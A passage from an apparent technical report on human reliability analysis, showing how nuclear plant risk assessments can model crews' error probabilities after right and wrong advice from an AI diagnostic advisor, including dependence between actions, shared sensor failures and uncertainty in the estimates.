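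0.66 = b + (1 − b)·a, which gives a = (0.66 − b) / (1 − b)

The analyst can then replace b with the crew's unaided HEP of 0.01 and keep a. The result is sensitive to the control group's error rate. If that rate was 30%, a is 0.51 and the crew's hW is 0.52. If it was 50%, a is 0.32 and hW is 0.33.

Unlike tutors, who make a single decision, a control-room crew that has accepted a wrong diagnosis keeps receiving evidence. Water keeps rising in the damaged generator, and the procedures require the crew to check the instruments again. If v is the probability that a misled crew recovers in time, hW becomes 0.01 + 0.99·a·(1 − v). The table uses an invented v of 0.5.

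| Treatment of the tutors' result | hW | HEP at w = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Entered unchanged | 0.66 | 0.0152 |
| Adjusted to the crew's own HEP, control group wrong 30% of the time | 0.52 | 0.0123 |
| Adjusted to the crew's own HEP, control group wrong 50% of the time | 0.33 | 0.0085 |
| As in row two, and half of misled crews recover | 0.26 | 0.0073 |
| As in row three, and half of misled crews recover | 0.17 | 0.0053 |

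The same experiment can therefore support any hW from 0.17 to 0.66, and the resulting HEP can be above or below the unaided 0.01. This range includes the running case's 0.3 but does not validate it, because the lower rows depend on a recovery probability that nobody measured. A reviewer should ask to see every adjustment, because each one after the first row favours the advisor.

Error rates also varied widely among tutors, with a standard deviation of 0.21, though part of that spread is chance because each tutor answered a limited number of questions. Crews may differ as much, so the PRA should represent hW as a distribution rather than a single value.

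The NRC already makes conversions of this kind. Xing and colleagues describe a process that collects human error data from nuclear simulators, operations in other industries and laboratory experiments, then sorts them by the condition and the part of the crew's thinking they concern. To integrate the data into a method, analysts separate error rates that mix several components, estimate the lowest HEPs, and check that the results are reasonable. The analyst converting the tutors' rate follows this recognised practice, but with one data point for the condition where the NRC has many.

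### What weakens the transfer

Participants in experiments are often novices. The tutors' result suggests that expertise helps a little, as it lowered the error rate after wrong advice from 75.5% to 66%. The Halden studies suggest a much larger gap between people trained in a plant's way of working and people without that training. The NRC deals with this problem by combining data from controlled experiments on licensed operators at Halden, a database of training scenarios called SACADA, and laboratory studies of novices in other fields. A further programme collects data on nuclear tasks from both novices and people with operating experience.

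The aids in these experiments are also wrong far more often than a plant would accept. The AI in *Adjust for Trust* was right 71% of the time in its well-calibrated version and 64% in its overconfident one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 physicians and advanced practice providers on 12 time-critical cases, using a simulated system that was right 75% of the time. These accuracies correspond to a w of 0.25 to 0.36, more than ten times the 0.02 in the running case. Researchers choose them because an aid that was wrong once in fifty cases would produce too few wrong answers to study.

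Frequent AI errors in an experiment can bias both hW and hR. A participant who catches the AI in a mistake every few cases has reason to check it more, so the experiment may underestimate hW for a crew that has seen a hundred right diagnoses in a row. The same suspicion makes people reject good advice, so the experiment overestimates hR. The size of the effect depends on what participants learn about the AI's accuracy. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) gave its participants no feedback after each decision and no information about the AI's accuracy, so they had little chance to judge the AI by its record.

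That experiment also shows why an analyst should recalculate an AI's error rate before using it. In each set of eight trials, the AI suggested the best target five times, a suboptimal one twice and the worst one once. Counting a suboptimal suggestion as half right gives an accuracy of 75%. But w is 0.375 if every suggestion other than the best counts as wrong, and 0.125 if only the worst does. The analyst has to use the same definition of wrong advice to estimate w and to sort the experiment's cases.

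Low stakes probably have the opposite effect and make hW look too high. Someone who loses nothing by being wrong may accept a suggestion to save effort, whereas a crew facing an accident has a strong reason to check. However, a crew under severe stress may check less.

The emergency procedures are the crew's main protection against wrong advice, and most laboratory tasks have no equivalent. They direct the crew to specific readings whatever the advisor displays, which should lower hW. But they work better in some ruptures than in others. Bye, Julius and Boring (2022), in *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs*, describe a scenario from an international comparison of HRA methods in which a broken steam line and failed sensors hid the radiation signs of a tube rupture. The steps that operators followed were likely to delay them in reaching the right procedure.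 One HRA team judged the procedures adequate because they were the industry standard. Every team that did not work through the individual steps got the HEP wrong.

An analyst who lowers hW because "the procedures will catch it" could repeat this mistake, especially if the advisor reads the same failed sensors and its display agrees with the early procedure steps.

### Estimating hR from response times

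A plant would need about 1,500 crew runs with right advice and no failures to show with 95% confidence that hR is below 0.002. Measuring response times can reduce this number, because every run produces a time even when the crew succeeds. The IDHEAS methods include the probability of failing because the crew needs more time than is available, which depends on the mean and standard deviation of the time needed and the time available. Xing and colleagues have collected times for isolating a ruptured steam generator in actual and simulated events.

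Suppose the crew has 30 minutes to isolate the generator and that the time it needs follows a normal distribution. With invented means and standard deviations, the HEPs are:

| Condition | Mean time needed | Standard deviation | Probability of exceeding 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 18 min | 5 min | 0.008 |
| Right advice | 15 min | 5 min | 0.0013 |
| Wrong advice | 25 min | 8 min | 0.27 |

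These values are close to the ones in the running case, and fifteen or twenty runs per row would be enough to estimate the means. The standard deviation is harder to estimate, and hR is sensitive to it. If it were 6 minutes with right advice instead of 5, hR would be 0.006, almost five times as high. With fifteen crews, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about a minute, which is too large to distinguish 5 minutes from 6. The method also counts only lateness. A crew that isolates the wrong generator after ten minutes has failed without being late, so the analyst has to count such cases separately and add them to hW.

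### Conditions that change one number more than the other

Time pressure shows why the analyst should adjust hR and hW separately. If the crew in the table had only 25 minutes, the HEP without an advisor would rise to 0.081, hR to 0.023 and hW to 0.5. That is a 17-fold increase in hR but less than a twofold increase in hW. The advisor would also become more valuable, with its break-even error rate rising from about 2.6% to about 12%, because saving three minutes matters more when the crew has less time. A single "time pressure" multiplier applied to the combined HEP would not capture these differences.

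The calculation assumes that crews keep checking as they did before. If they drop their checks to save time, hR falls a little and hW rises a lot, which the table cannot show. There are too few data to say which effect is stronger in a control room. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* addresses a similar question in medicine. Its participants handled three cases without AI, three with a display that summarised the incoming information, and six with both the summary and a recommendation, so their results can separate the benefit of organised data from the effect of the recommendation.

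The order in which the crew sees data and advice also affects hR and hW differently. Plant managers could delay the advisor's diagnosis until the crew has recorded its own. The crew could then compare its diagnosis with the display, so hW should fall, but the delay would slow the response when the advice is right. Suppose the rule adds two minutes after right advice and cuts hW from 0.27 to 0.15. On the 30-minute table, hR rises from 0.0013 to 0.0047. The HEP then rises from 0.0067 to 0.0076 if w is 0.02, but falls from 0.0147 to 0.0119 if w is 0.05. The rule lowers the HEP only if the advisor is wrong in more than about 2.8% of ruptures.

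A rule to check everything has a similar drawback. Bye cites a 2014 study by Kim and others in which computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload, especially through confirming steps. The crew in the Halden follow-up caught the errors by checking everything, and Bye asks how that affects workload. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but also rejected having to review each of its recommendations. An analyst who bases hW on full checking needs evidence that crews still do it after some years, and should account for the time it takes when estimating hR.

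Experience with the advisor seems to raise hW as long as the advisor performs well. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports that over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when interactions were short and spread over a longer period. This is consistent with the behavior of the operators who put away their paper procedures. An hW estimated from a first-day simulator session is therefore probably too low for a crew that has used the advisor for a year.

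The effect could reverse after a visible mistake. A crew that has just seen the advisor misdiagnose an accident may ignore its next correct diagnosis, which would move hR towards h0 and lower hW. How far hR moves and how long it takes to recover matter for a plant whose advisor has made such a mistake, but none of the control-room studies above measures either.

Difficulty affects hW most. The same paper found that when users were very uncertain, a bare recommendation did little for their understanding and left them little choice but to accept it. Bye reports a similar pattern in control-room teams. Ratings of a crew's team cognition, which includes how well its members consult and back each other up, had almost no correlation with diagnosis time in a standard scenario (0.01), but a correlation of −0.60 in a complex one, where higher-rated crews tended to be faster. If an experiment uses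 textbook ruptures, strong and weak crews will look alike, and the resulting hW won't show which crews are most likely to follow a wrong display.

### Measuring both numbers at one plant

The most useful evidence for a particular plant would come from its own crews and display. Each crew would first use the advisor in routine training, with correct diagnoses, until it had some experience of the advisor's reliability. It would then face one simulated tube rupture in which the display names the wrong accident. Each crew can supply only one such run, because it will be wary of the advisor after the first wrong diagnosis.

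If six of twenty crews fail, the estimate of hW is 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At w = 0.02 and hR = 0.002, that interval puts the HEP between 0.0043 and 0.0128. This range includes the unaided HEP of 0.01, so the result would not show that the advisor helps. It would exclude the tutors' 0.66 for hW, and the recordings would show whether the crews that failed had skipped a check or misread its result. Crews could do the runs with right advice during ordinary training, which would supply response times for estimating hR.

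If a plant can measure hW but has no credible value for hR, the analyst can set hR equal to h0 and claim no benefit from right advice. The HEP is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0158. This estimate cannot justify installing the advisor as a safety improvement, but it can show that the harm is limited. That may be enough if the plant wants the advisor for another reason and an HEP of 0.016 is acceptable in the PRA.

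## Accounting for dependence between advisor, operators and later actions

An HEP of 0.016 may be acceptable for one action, but a tube rupture calls for several, and the crew works from the same display throughout. After isolating the damaged generator, the crew must cool and depressurise the reactor. If the PRA simply multiplies the two HEPs, it assumes that a crew that has failed at the first action is no more likely than any other to fail at the second. An advisor can make that assumption wrong in three ways:

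- The operators adopt the advisor's judgement, so its error becomes theirs.
- The advisor and the operators read the same failed sensor, so both go wrong even if neither influences the other.
- One wrong diagnosis steers several later actions, so they tend to fail together.

### THERP's dependence levels as a stand-in for hW

Most analysts still quantify dependence with five formulas from THERP. Each gives the probability that a task fails, given that the task before it has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)·k, where k is the probability that the second task fails on its own and a is the degree of dependence.

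An analyst without data on hW can estimate it by treating the wrong advice as the first failure and the crew's response as the second, with k set to the unaided HEP of 0.01. The last column below uses the resulting hW in the four-path tree, with w at 0.02 and hR at 0.002.

| Level | Formula | Degree of dependence a | Stand-in for hW | HEP with the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0022 |
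| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 5% | 0.0595 | 0.0032 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 14.3% | 0.151 | 0.0050 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50% | 0.505 | 0.0121 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.0220 |

The choice of dependence level determines whether the advisor appears to help. With moderate dependence, the advisor halves the unaided HEP, but with high dependence it raises the HEP by a fifth. The advisor has no effect on the HEP at about 40% dependence, which falls between THERP's moderate and high levels.

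The experimental rates also fall in or near the range between moderate and high dependence. The earlier conversion of the tutors' error rate, which used the same formula, gave values for a of 0.51 and 0.32, or 0.26 and 0.16 if half of the misled crews recover. The running case's hW of 0.3, which corresponds to 29%, is in the same range. High dependence is therefore the safer default. An analyst who wants to use moderate dependence needs evidence that crews at that plant recover from wrong advice.

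The scale also has weaknesses that matter more for an advisor than for two successive human tasks. According to Yang and Park, analysts choose the level from factors such as how close the tasks are in function, space and time. A diagnosis display is in the same room as the crew, concerns the same function and appears at the same moment, so these factors would always suggest strong dependence, but they do not cover whether the wrong diagnosis is plausible. The earlier failure probabilities of 0.1 after a surprising wrong diagnosis and 0.5 after a plausible one correspond to degrees of dependence of 9% and 49%, and one level cannot represent both.

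The formulas also give little credit for a good crew. If training cut k from 0.01 to 0.001, hW under high dependence would still be about 0.5. That may be right for a crew that follows the display without checking it, but training in diagnosis should help a crew that does check. hW can also never fall below k, although an obviously wrong diagnosis might prompt a crew to look harder than it would have without the advisor.

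*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft THERP handbook, considers dependence between two operators at the same panels as well as between one person's successive tasks. The two-operator case is closer to that of an operator beside an advisor. But THERP's five levels of dependence have no documented technical basis, as Yang and Park point out, and the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Herberger and Boring add that the levels do not consistently span the range of possible dependence.

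Yang and Park have begun to estimate the degrees of dependence from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Pairs with no joint failures would have scored zero, and the list includes none, so it is biased towards high values. They also had to take k from SPAR-H. The same programme recorded students diagnosing a steam generator tube rupture and isolating the generator. An analysis of those runs would be more relevant to the running case, though they also had no advisor.

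### Two actions that rely on the same advice

Suppose that isolating the generator and the later cooldown both rely on the advisor's diagnosis. Each has the same inputs as before (w = 0.02, hR = 0.002, hW = 0.3), and once the crew has received the advice, its two responses are independent. The probability that both actions fail is

(1 − w)·hR² + w·hW² = 0.98 × 0.000004 + 0.02 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0018

Taken separately, each action has an HEP of 0.00796. Multiplying the two HEPs gives 0.000063, about 28 times too low. With three such actions, the true joint error probability is 0.00054, and the product is about a thousand times too low.

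The product goes wrong because a failure at the first action is evidence about the advice. Before the crew acts, the probability that the advice is wrong is 2%. Once the crew has failed to isolate the generator, it is 0.006/0.00796, or 75%. The second action then fails with probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.002 ≈ 0.227, not 0.00796. In general, the joint probability exceeds the product by

w·(1 − w)·(hW − hR)²

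so the error is largest for an advisor that crews depend on heavily.

Assuming the responses are independent is probably optimistic. A crew that has accepted the wrong diagnosis for the isolation will often still believe it when the cooldown begins. If every such crew failed again, the joint probability would be about 0.006. It could be lower than 0.0018 if the advisor corrected its diagnosis between the two actions or a new shift arrived.

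An unaided crew can also carry a wrong diagnosis from one action to the next, so a fair comparison has to allow for dependence both with and without the advisor. The table applies THERP's dependence levels to the two actions, first for an unaided crew with an HEP of 0.01 and then within each branch of the tree.

| Dependence between the two actions | Both fail, no advisor | Both fail, with advisor |
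|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0001 | 0.0018 |
| Low | 0.0006 | 0.0021 |
| Moderate | 0.0015 | 0.0027 |
| High | 0.0051 | 0.0049 |

The advisor lowers the HEP of each action by a fifth, but it raises the probability that both fail unless dependence is already high. If core damage requires both failures, as in the simplified cut set, installing the advisor could lower every individual HEP and still increase the plant's risk.

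### Why an interface multiplier misses the link

An analyst who represents the advisor as an interface condition gives each action a multiplier of 0.796. Both HEPs are then correct. But each multiplier changes only the HEP of its own event, so the PRA does not record that both multipliers came from the same display. Unless the analyst also accounts for this dependence, the software multiplies the HEPs and reports 0.000063. It may then drop the cut set from the results, because PRA software discards combinations below a chosen frequency.

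The separate dependence step in SPAR-H, or the one in the NRC's 1983 procedure for THERP, could correct this. The analyst would need a degree of dependence of about 22% to get the right answer. THERP's moderate level gives a joint probability of 0.0012, a third too low, and its high level gives 0.0040, more than twice the true value. A cautious analyst would choose the high level. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* reports that good-practice guidance for HRA recommends this level as the default for screening.

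That correction has to change whenever the advisor changes. If the vendor cut w to 0.001, the correct dependence between the two actions would fall from 22% to about 4%. An analyst who updated only the multiplier would keep a dependence level that is too high.

In the separate-agent representation, "advice wrong" is one basic event that appears in the logic of both actions. Solving the model gives a cut set that contains the wrong advice once, along with the two crew failures, and contributes 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.3. The analyst has to use the same event in both places. If the two events had different names, even with the same probability, the model would again treat them as independent.

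### What IDHEAS-DEP can hold

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) is newer NRC guidance on dependence. It explains why a second action becomes more likely to fail, whereas THERP only assigns a level of dependence. The NRC asked for public comments on the guidance by 26 January 2026 in a notice of 25 November 2025, *Research Information Letter Report* (NRC, 2025).

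The analyst starts with two human failure events in the same cut set and considers them in order of time. The first step is to check for five relationships between them: the same functions or systems, closeness in time, the same personnel, the same location and the same procedure. If none applies, the events are independent. In the second step, the analyst looks at the ways in which each relationship could make the second action harder, discards those that do not apply, and rates the rest as low, medium or high. Each rating has a value Pd, and

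dependent HEP = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − Pd₁)(1 − Pd₂)…

where P₂ is the second action's own HEP. With one factor this is THERP's formula again, with Pd as the degree of dependence. An optional third step recalculates the HEP in IDHEAS-ECA with the changed conditions.

None of the five relationships is a shared advisor or a shared source of information. The closest is "same personnel", because a crew can carry a wrong picture of the accident from one action to the next. A high rating for that relationship has a Pd of 0.3, which gives a second HEP of 0.306 and a joint probability of 0.0024, about a third above the 0.0018 from the tree. A medium rating has a Pd of 0.1 and gives a joint probability of 0.0009, half the value from the tree.

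An analyst can therefore reach a reasonable number, but the guidance gives several reasons not to. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. The advisor's wrong diagnosis is such a condition, because it is on the screen whether or not the crew isolates the generator. Their model covers the effect of the first failure on the second, whereas the advisor is a common cause of both. An analyst who followed the warning strictly could count only the effects of the first failure, such as the crew becoming more committed to its mistake.

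The example reasons for discarding a factor are also risky when the crew has an AI advisor. They include a shift technical advisor who could question the crew's interpretation, and the difficulty of maintaining a mistaken interpretation while using well-practised emergency procedures. Both are sensible for an unaided crew, but a technical advisor who looks at the same display is less independent than the guidance assumes, and a diagnosis repeated on the display should not count as a new cue. If the analyst discards every factor, the joint probability returns to 0.000063.

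An analyst could also overestimate dependence by giving the same wrong picture of the accident a high rating under functions, personnel and procedure. Combining the three values (0.3, 0.3 and 0.35) raises the second HEP to 0.68, three times the 0.227 in the tree. Kichline and colleagues provide a summary table partly so that analysts can check for such double counting.

The guidance also treats the dependence between two failures as broken if the crew succeeds at a relevant action between them. This may not hold when the actions share an advisor. Suppose the crew fails at one action, succeeds at the next and then faces a third, all relying on the same advice. With the running values, the probability that the advice is wrong is still 68%, and the third action fails with probability 0.21. The rule works if the crew succeeded because it found the right diagnosis, but not if the action was correct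 under either diagnosis, as tripping the reactor might be.

Some of the guidance fits an advisor well. Time lost on a wrong diagnosis leaves less time for the next action, and the analyst can account for this through the ratio of time available to time required. A ratio between 1 and 2 gives a Pd of 0.1, and a ratio above 4 has a negligible effect. If setting the second HEP to 1 does not change the PRA's result, the analyst may not need a dependence analysis, whatever the advisor does.

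The practical solution is to model right and wrong advice as separate branches of the tree, which accounts for the common cause, and then to apply IDHEAS-DEP within each branch to the remaining dependence between the crew's own actions.

### A shared failure event

A method from EPRI comes closer to what analysts need to model an advisor. In *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe how the analyst looks for a credible reason why a group of actions would fail together and writes a short narrative of it. The analyst then adds that reason to the PRA as one event, connected to each action through an OR gate, just as analysts model a common cause that disables several pumps.

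"The display names the wrong accident and the crew follows it" is such a narrative. In the running example, this event would have a probability of 0.0018. The analyst should subtract this from each of the two individual HEPs, because otherwise each would rise to about 0.0098.

Thornsbury and colleagues offer two ways to quantify the event. The first takes the lowest probability of cognitive failure in the group, which here would be 0.00796 if the whole HEP is cognitive, over four times too high. The second analyses the shared failure directly with the same HRA method as the individual actions, which for an advisor means estimating w and hW. When less than an hour is available and the analysis finds no other shared cause, they also recommend a fallback of 0.0005 to cover crews who pursue the wrong goal. An analyst who overlooked the advisor and used the fallback would get less than a third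 of the right value. Reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method in 2026, but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

### A common sensor in a Bayesian network

So far, the tree links failures only through the advice. It leaves out the shared sensor, which also seems to be missing from Lee and colleagues' tube rupture model.

In a Bayesian network, the analyst adds a node S for the state of the sensor and draws arrows from it to the advice A and to each crew action F. The advice also has an arrow to each action. The probability that both actions fail is then a sum over the states of the sensor and the advice:

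P(F₁, F₂) = Σ P(S) × P(A | S) × P(F₁ | A, S) × P(F₂ | A, S)

Suppose a sensor that both the advisor and the crew rely on has failed in 5% of ruptures. The working-sensor values come from the running case, and the failed-sensor values are invented. When the sensor has failed, hW is 0.6, because the crew's own check no longer reveals the error.

| Sensor | Share of ruptures | w | hR | hW | HEP of one action | Both actions fail |
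|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.0080 | 0.0018 |
| Failed | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.136 | 0.072 |
| All ruptures | 1 | 0.029 | | | 0.0144 | 0.0053 |

Five percent of ruptures account for almost half of the HEP and two-thirds of the joint failures. Multiplying the two overall HEPs would give a joint failure probability of 0.0002, about 26 times too low. Averaging w, hR and hW over all ruptures before using the tree would give an HEP of 0.0120 instead of 0.0144. This is the same covariance effect as in Strigini and colleagues' X-ray example.

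The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the advice is wrong, the probability that the sensor has failed rises from 5% to 34%. So in about a third of the cases where the advice is wrong, checking it against that sensor would not help. A plant could require crews to check the advice against information the advisor does not use, such as a water sample or a report from an operator near the steam lines.

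With one sensor, an analyst can get the same result by splitting the rupture into two scenarios in the event tree. With ten sensors there are 1,024 combinations of working and failed, and a network is much easier to manage than separate scenarios. The PRA may already include the sensor's failure as a basic event for another purpose, such as modelling a failure of automatic protection. If so, the network has to use that same event, or the model will treat the sensor as failed in one place and working in another.

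Hamza criticises both THERP-style scales and existing linked Bayesian networks for treating each human failure event as a whole. His framework divides the event into specific ways of failing and connects those, with separate links for diagnosis, decision and action. This would be an improvement for modelling an advisor. A wrong diagnosis should link the crew's understanding during isolation and cooldown, but it is no reason to expect that an operator who turns the wrong valve during isolation will do the same during cooldown.

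### One model serving several units

Many sites have more than one reactor, and a plant owner would probably install the same advisor in each. Sharing an advisor matters little for the running case, because two tube ruptures at once are extremely unlikely. It matters more for events that affect the whole site, such as an earthquake or the loss of outside power, because the units then face similar conditions and the software receives similar data.

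The arithmetic is the same, with two crews in place of two actions. With the inputs of the running case, if advice that is wrong at one unit is always wrong at the other, both crews fail with probability 0.0018. Treating the units as independent gives 0.000063. The assumption that the crews respond independently to the advice is easier to defend here, since they are different people. If the units' data differ somewhat, so that an error at one is repeated at the other 80% of the time, the joint probability is still about 0.0014.

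A shared control room removes even that independence. Hamza reports that NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, sought approval for three operators to run up to twelve modules from one room. The same operators would receive the same wrong advice about several modules while keeping the others running. Hamza found limited work on dependence between the units of a site, and almost none on dependence between modules.

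Installing a different vendor's advisor in the second unit would help only to the extent that the two products make different mistakes. To find out, the site would have to run both on the same simulated accidents, with the same failed sensors, and count the cases that both get wrong.

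## Choosing a representation and defending the estimate

Modelling an advisor's errors as separate events requires estimates of w, hR and hW, and many control-room aids do not justify that effort. An analyst can first check whether the choice of representation matters, with a method from the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (NUREG-1792, 2005). The NRC suggests starting with deliberately high HEPs, generally at least 0.1 for one action during an accident and at least 0.05 for several actions together.

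In the tube rupture, the least favourable HEP considered below is 0.092, so 0.1 covers it. If the plant's risk is still acceptable at that value, the analyst can defend either representation. The value of 0.05 for several actions is less safe, because with w at 0.1 and hW at 0.9 the crew fails at both the isolation and the cooldown with probability 0.081. The analyst should therefore use at least 0.1 for the pair too. The NRC warns against leaving such values in a finished model, because they exaggerate the importance of some actions at the expense of others.

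### Five questions about the advisor

If the choice does matter, the analyst can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the advisor state a judgement that operators can adopt without redoing the work? If not, the operators still have to interpret the readings, and an interface rating describes how well the display helps them do it. If so, a wrong output can replace the crew's own diagnosis, and the rating has no term for that.
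2. Does w change between scenarios? If it does, a multiplier that is correct for an ordinary rupture will be wrong for one with a failed sensor.
3. Is w·hW large beside hR? In the running case it is 0.006 against 0.002. If it were below a tenth of hR, leaving it out would change the HEP by less than 10%.
4. Do other actions or sensors share the advisor's failures? If they do, the PRA needs one event that appears everywhere the failure has an effect, and a multiplier cannot provide it.
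5. Are there data for the extra parameters? If not, the analyst can use limits, such as hW = 1 or hR = h0, and see whether the conclusion survives.

If the answer to the first question is "no", this suggests modelling the advisor as an interface condition. If it is "yes", a "yes" to any of the next three questions is enough reason to model the advisor as a separate event. If the answers to those three are all "no", a single HEP is enough, though the analyst should still calculate it from w, hR and hW.

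The fifth question decides which numbers to use, not which representation, because an interface rating also implies a value for w.

A "no" to the third question is hard to justify for a diagnosis. With hW at 0.3, w would have to be below about 0.0007, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 4,500 independent trials without an error.

The NRC's advice on splitting human failure events supports this procedure. The NRC recommends separate events when parts of a task have different effects, depend on very different PSFs, or are linked to other actions in the PRA. This advice is about subtasks, but a crew's responses to right and wrong advice meet all three conditions. Wrong advice can lead the crew to isolate the intact generator, gives them conflicting information to resolve, and can also mislead them during the cooldown. The NRC accepts a single event if the analyst assumes the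 worst consequence and the worst PSFs. Here that would mean an HEP of 0.3 for every rupture, thirty times the unaided value, which few plants would accept in order to simplify the model.

### Three control-room aids

The table applies the questions to a screen that plots readings over time, a computerised procedure that marks its own steps as met or not met, and the diagnostic advisor.

| Question | Trend display | Self-evaluating procedure | Diagnostic advisor |
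|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement that operators can adopt? | No | Yes, one step at a time | Yes |
| Does w change between scenarios? | Not applicable | Yes, mainly when a sensor fails | Yes |
| Is w·hW large beside hR? | Not applicable | Depends on how crews check | Yes, on the illustrative values |
| Shared failures? | Sensors, which the PRA may already include | Sensors and successive steps | Sensors and later actions |
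| Data? | Existing interface ratings | Some crew observations, no published rates | Very few |
| Representation | Interface condition | Separate event for wrong marks, unless crews verify every step | Separate event |

The trend display is the easiest case. It can still freeze or lose its signal, and the analyst can model that as an equipment failure. If the vendor adds a forecast, such as the time until a generator overfills, operators could act on it without reading the curve, and the answer to the first question becomes "yes".

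Analysts could disagree about how to model the self-evaluating procedure. An interface condition is defensible at a plant whose rules require verification and whose simulator records show that crews do it. An analyst could argue for using one at any plant, on the grounds that a mark beside a step is hardly a judgement, since an operator can compare one reading with one limit in seconds. But the Halden participants who missed false green checkmarks also had an easy check available, whereas the plant crew that verified everything avoided the problem. At other plants, the analyst should therefore add an event for a wrong mark, at least for the steps where it would stop the crew from isolating the generator. If the software only compares readings with limits, most wrong marks will come from bad inputs, so the analyst should link the new event to the sensor failures already in the PRA.

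For the diagnostic advisor, Bye would probably dispute the last row, since he expects methods that start from the human to remain usable with AI. His position is easier to reconcile with a separate event than it first appears, because the methods he defends can estimate hR and hW, which describe people, but not w, which depends on the software and the accident. The disagreement is about whether w needs its own place in the model. Bye's argument that AI adds no new failure modes does not settle this, because a conventional diagnosis program would also need a w.

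### The running case with its inputs varied

With a "good" interface rating in SPAR-H, the HEP is 0.005. With the advisor's errors as separate events, it is 0.00796, about 59% higher. Both figures cover only diagnosis, but the NRC asks analysts to consider execution too. Adding SPAR-H's 0.001 for the action raises them to 0.006 and about 0.009. The comparison below omits the action term because it is the same in both models.

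A 59% gap is small for HRA, where teams' estimates for the same event can differ by much more. The table shows how the second figure changes with w and hW when hR stays at 0.002.

| | hW = 0.1 | hW = 0.3 | hW = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 0.0065 |
| w = 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.0080 | 0.0200 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.0118 | 0.0318 | 0.0918 |

The largest value is 37 times the smallest. The unaided HEP is 0.01, so the advisor helps in every cell of the first row and in none of the last. In the middle row, whether it helps depends on the crew. If a plant can run only one measurement campaign, it should probably measure w, since the advisor helps any crew if w is low enough and almost no crew if w is high.

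#### Is a range of 37 times harder to defend?

An analyst could object that such a wide range shows nobody knows the answer, whereas 0.005 comes from an established method that a reviewer can repeat. The objection is partly right, because the ends of the range are invented here, and a range without evidence is no better founded than a single figure without it.

But 37 is not unusual, since the NRC describes a factor of 10 to 100, or even more, between the lower and upper bounds of an HEP as typical. The 0.005 is also uncertain, and reporting it without a range omits that uncertainty. A reviewer can repeat the calculation, 0.01 × 0.5, but cannot tell why the analyst chose 0.5 for the advisor. With the range, the reviewer can challenge a particular input and see how changing it affects the result.

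The range may also be too wide or too narrow, depending on how w and hW vary together. If crews check a reliable advisor less, a low w goes with a high hW, and the plausible cells are 0.0065 and 0.0118, which differ by less than a factor of two. If a failed sensor misleads both the advisor and the crew, both inputs rise together, and the full range applies. The analyst should state which relationship the estimate assumes.

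#### The mean is worse than the best estimate

The NRC asks for the mean of each HEP that is not a deliberately conservative value. Suppose the analyst gives the low, middle and high values of w probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, does the same for hW, and treats the two as independent. The mean of w is 0.036 and the mean of hW is 0.4, so the mean HEP is

0.96375 × 0.002 + 0.03625 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0164

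The mean is twice the central estimate of 0.00796 and higher than the unaided value of 0.01, even though the advisor helps in cells with a combined probability of 62.5%. The worst cell has a probability of about 6% but supplies 35% of the mean. An analyst who reports 0.00796 as the mean understates the risk by half, even if 0.02 and 0.3 are the best single guesses.

The NRC notes that a lognormal distribution, a common choice for HEPs, can produce probabilities above 1 when the HEP is high. If hW had a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.3 and a 95th percentile of 0.9, about 3.6% of the distribution would be above 1. A beta distribution avoids this because its upper limit is 1.

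A filing for the running case could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Events | Advice wrong; crew fails to isolate after right advice; crew fails to isolate after wrong advice |
| Separate consequence | Crew isolates the intact generator |
| Inputs | w = 0.02 (0.005 to 0.1); hR = 0.002; hW = 0.3 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| Result for diagnosis | Central estimate 0.008; mean 0.016; range 0.0025 to 0.092 |
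| Comparison | Unaided crew 0.01; "good" interface rating 0.005 |
| Shared failures | The same "advice wrong" event in the cooldown; the existing pressure-sensor event |
| Basis | Illustrative inputs, to be replaced by test runs and simulator results |
| Valid for | Named software version, display layout and crew training |
| Claim | No safety credit for the advisor |

The last row follows from the mean. The plant could change it with evidence that w is below 0.008, the break-even value if crews always fail after wrong advice.

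### Hybrid models

The separate event and the PSFs can work together. The most useful hybrid gives "advice wrong" its own event and uses PSFs to adjust hR and hW separately:

HEP = (1 − w)·hR′ + w·hW′

Here hR′ and hW′ are the two HEPs after adjustment for the conditions in the scenario. Suppose a bad condition, such as extreme stress, has a multiplier of 5. Plain multiplication would turn an hW of 0.3 into 1.5, which is impossible. SPAR-H's correction formula, borrowed here to keep the result below 1, gives 0.68 for hW′ and 0.0099 for hR′, which makes the combined HEP 0.023. Multiplying the unadjusted combined HEP of 0.00796 by 5 would give 0.040, about 70% too high, because hW has much less room to rise than hR.

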